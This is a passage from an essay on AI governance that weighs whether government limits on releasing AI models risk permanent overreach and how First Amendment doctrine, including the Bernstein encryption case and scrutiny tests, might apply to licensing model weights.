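Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each new dual-use technology will give governments a reason to expand their powers permanently. They cite dynamite, which terrorists used widely after its invention, and say the attacks helped bring about the expansion of FBI surveillance. In their other examples, though, Congress narrowed the 1995 bill on bomb-making instructions, and the government abandoned its controls on encryption.

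The record from 2026 is also mixed. According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model in June, but lifted that restriction when it lifted Anthropic's. But by October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

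Companies' proposals can also raise the suspicion that a narrow restriction would amount to a ban. Anthropic denied wanting to ban open-weight models, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argued that the company wanted to ban everything that makes them good. A requirement that nobody could ever misuse the weights would amount to a ban, because no open developer could meet it, but a requirement to test for one catastrophic ability need not.

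Some restrictions are easier to widen than others. A provider can add a subject to its list of blocked requests overnight, and customers may not notice, whereas adding a subject to a training filter affects only future models. Stimson warns that access restrictions can become a source of political leverage over companies, which is a good reason to publish the criteria and have someone outside the executive review them. An expiry date would also help, because officials would have to show that a model still added serious risk before renewing a restriction.

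### Free-speech limits on licensing

American courts may impose some of these safeguards. The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech, but it does not stop a company from filtering its own training data or checking its customers. Legal problems arise when a government requires those measures or decides who may publish a model.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether model weights are speech. The main precedent is a 1990s case about encryption software written by Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to another Lawfare article, he needed the State Department's permission to share his program and the paper describing it. A district court held that both the paper and the program's source code, which people can read, were protected speech.

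Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think model weights are probably less like speech than training algorithms are. Engineers discuss the algorithms used to train a model, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Weights instruct a machine, like the compiled code that an appeals court declined to treat as speech in Bernstein's case. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI but still advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models strong protection.

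In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. He also thinks a company's choice of training data and guardrails is a form of editorial control. If courts agreed, a law requiring developers to filter out virology would face a serious challenge, even though developers can lawfully choose the same filter themselves.

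Whether the law survived a challenge would depend largely on how a court classified it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a rule that targets particular subjects, which means the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. They apply an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules that do not depend on the content of speech. Mark and Scher expect a ban on bioweapon instructions to face strict scrutiny but think it could survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less confident about rules meant to prevent loss of control, a risk some judges may find too abstract.

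Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that courts will apply a lenient test to limits on models with hazardous capabilities. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts may strike down even transparency laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe California as an early test of whether a state can make AI companies disclose information.

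Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers should not wait for the courts to decide whether weights are speech, and should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights either way. Mark and Scher identify four protections that courts have required when officials license speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

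These protections would also address part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, because officials could not withhold approval from any model that worried them. A framework that the administration keeps secret would not meet the requirement for clear standards. Prompt decisions may be harder to guarantee, since Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary administrative procedure can keep pace with AI.

Winning in court might not keep information scarce. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. A foreign company could likewise undercut a refused licence by releasing a similar AI model.
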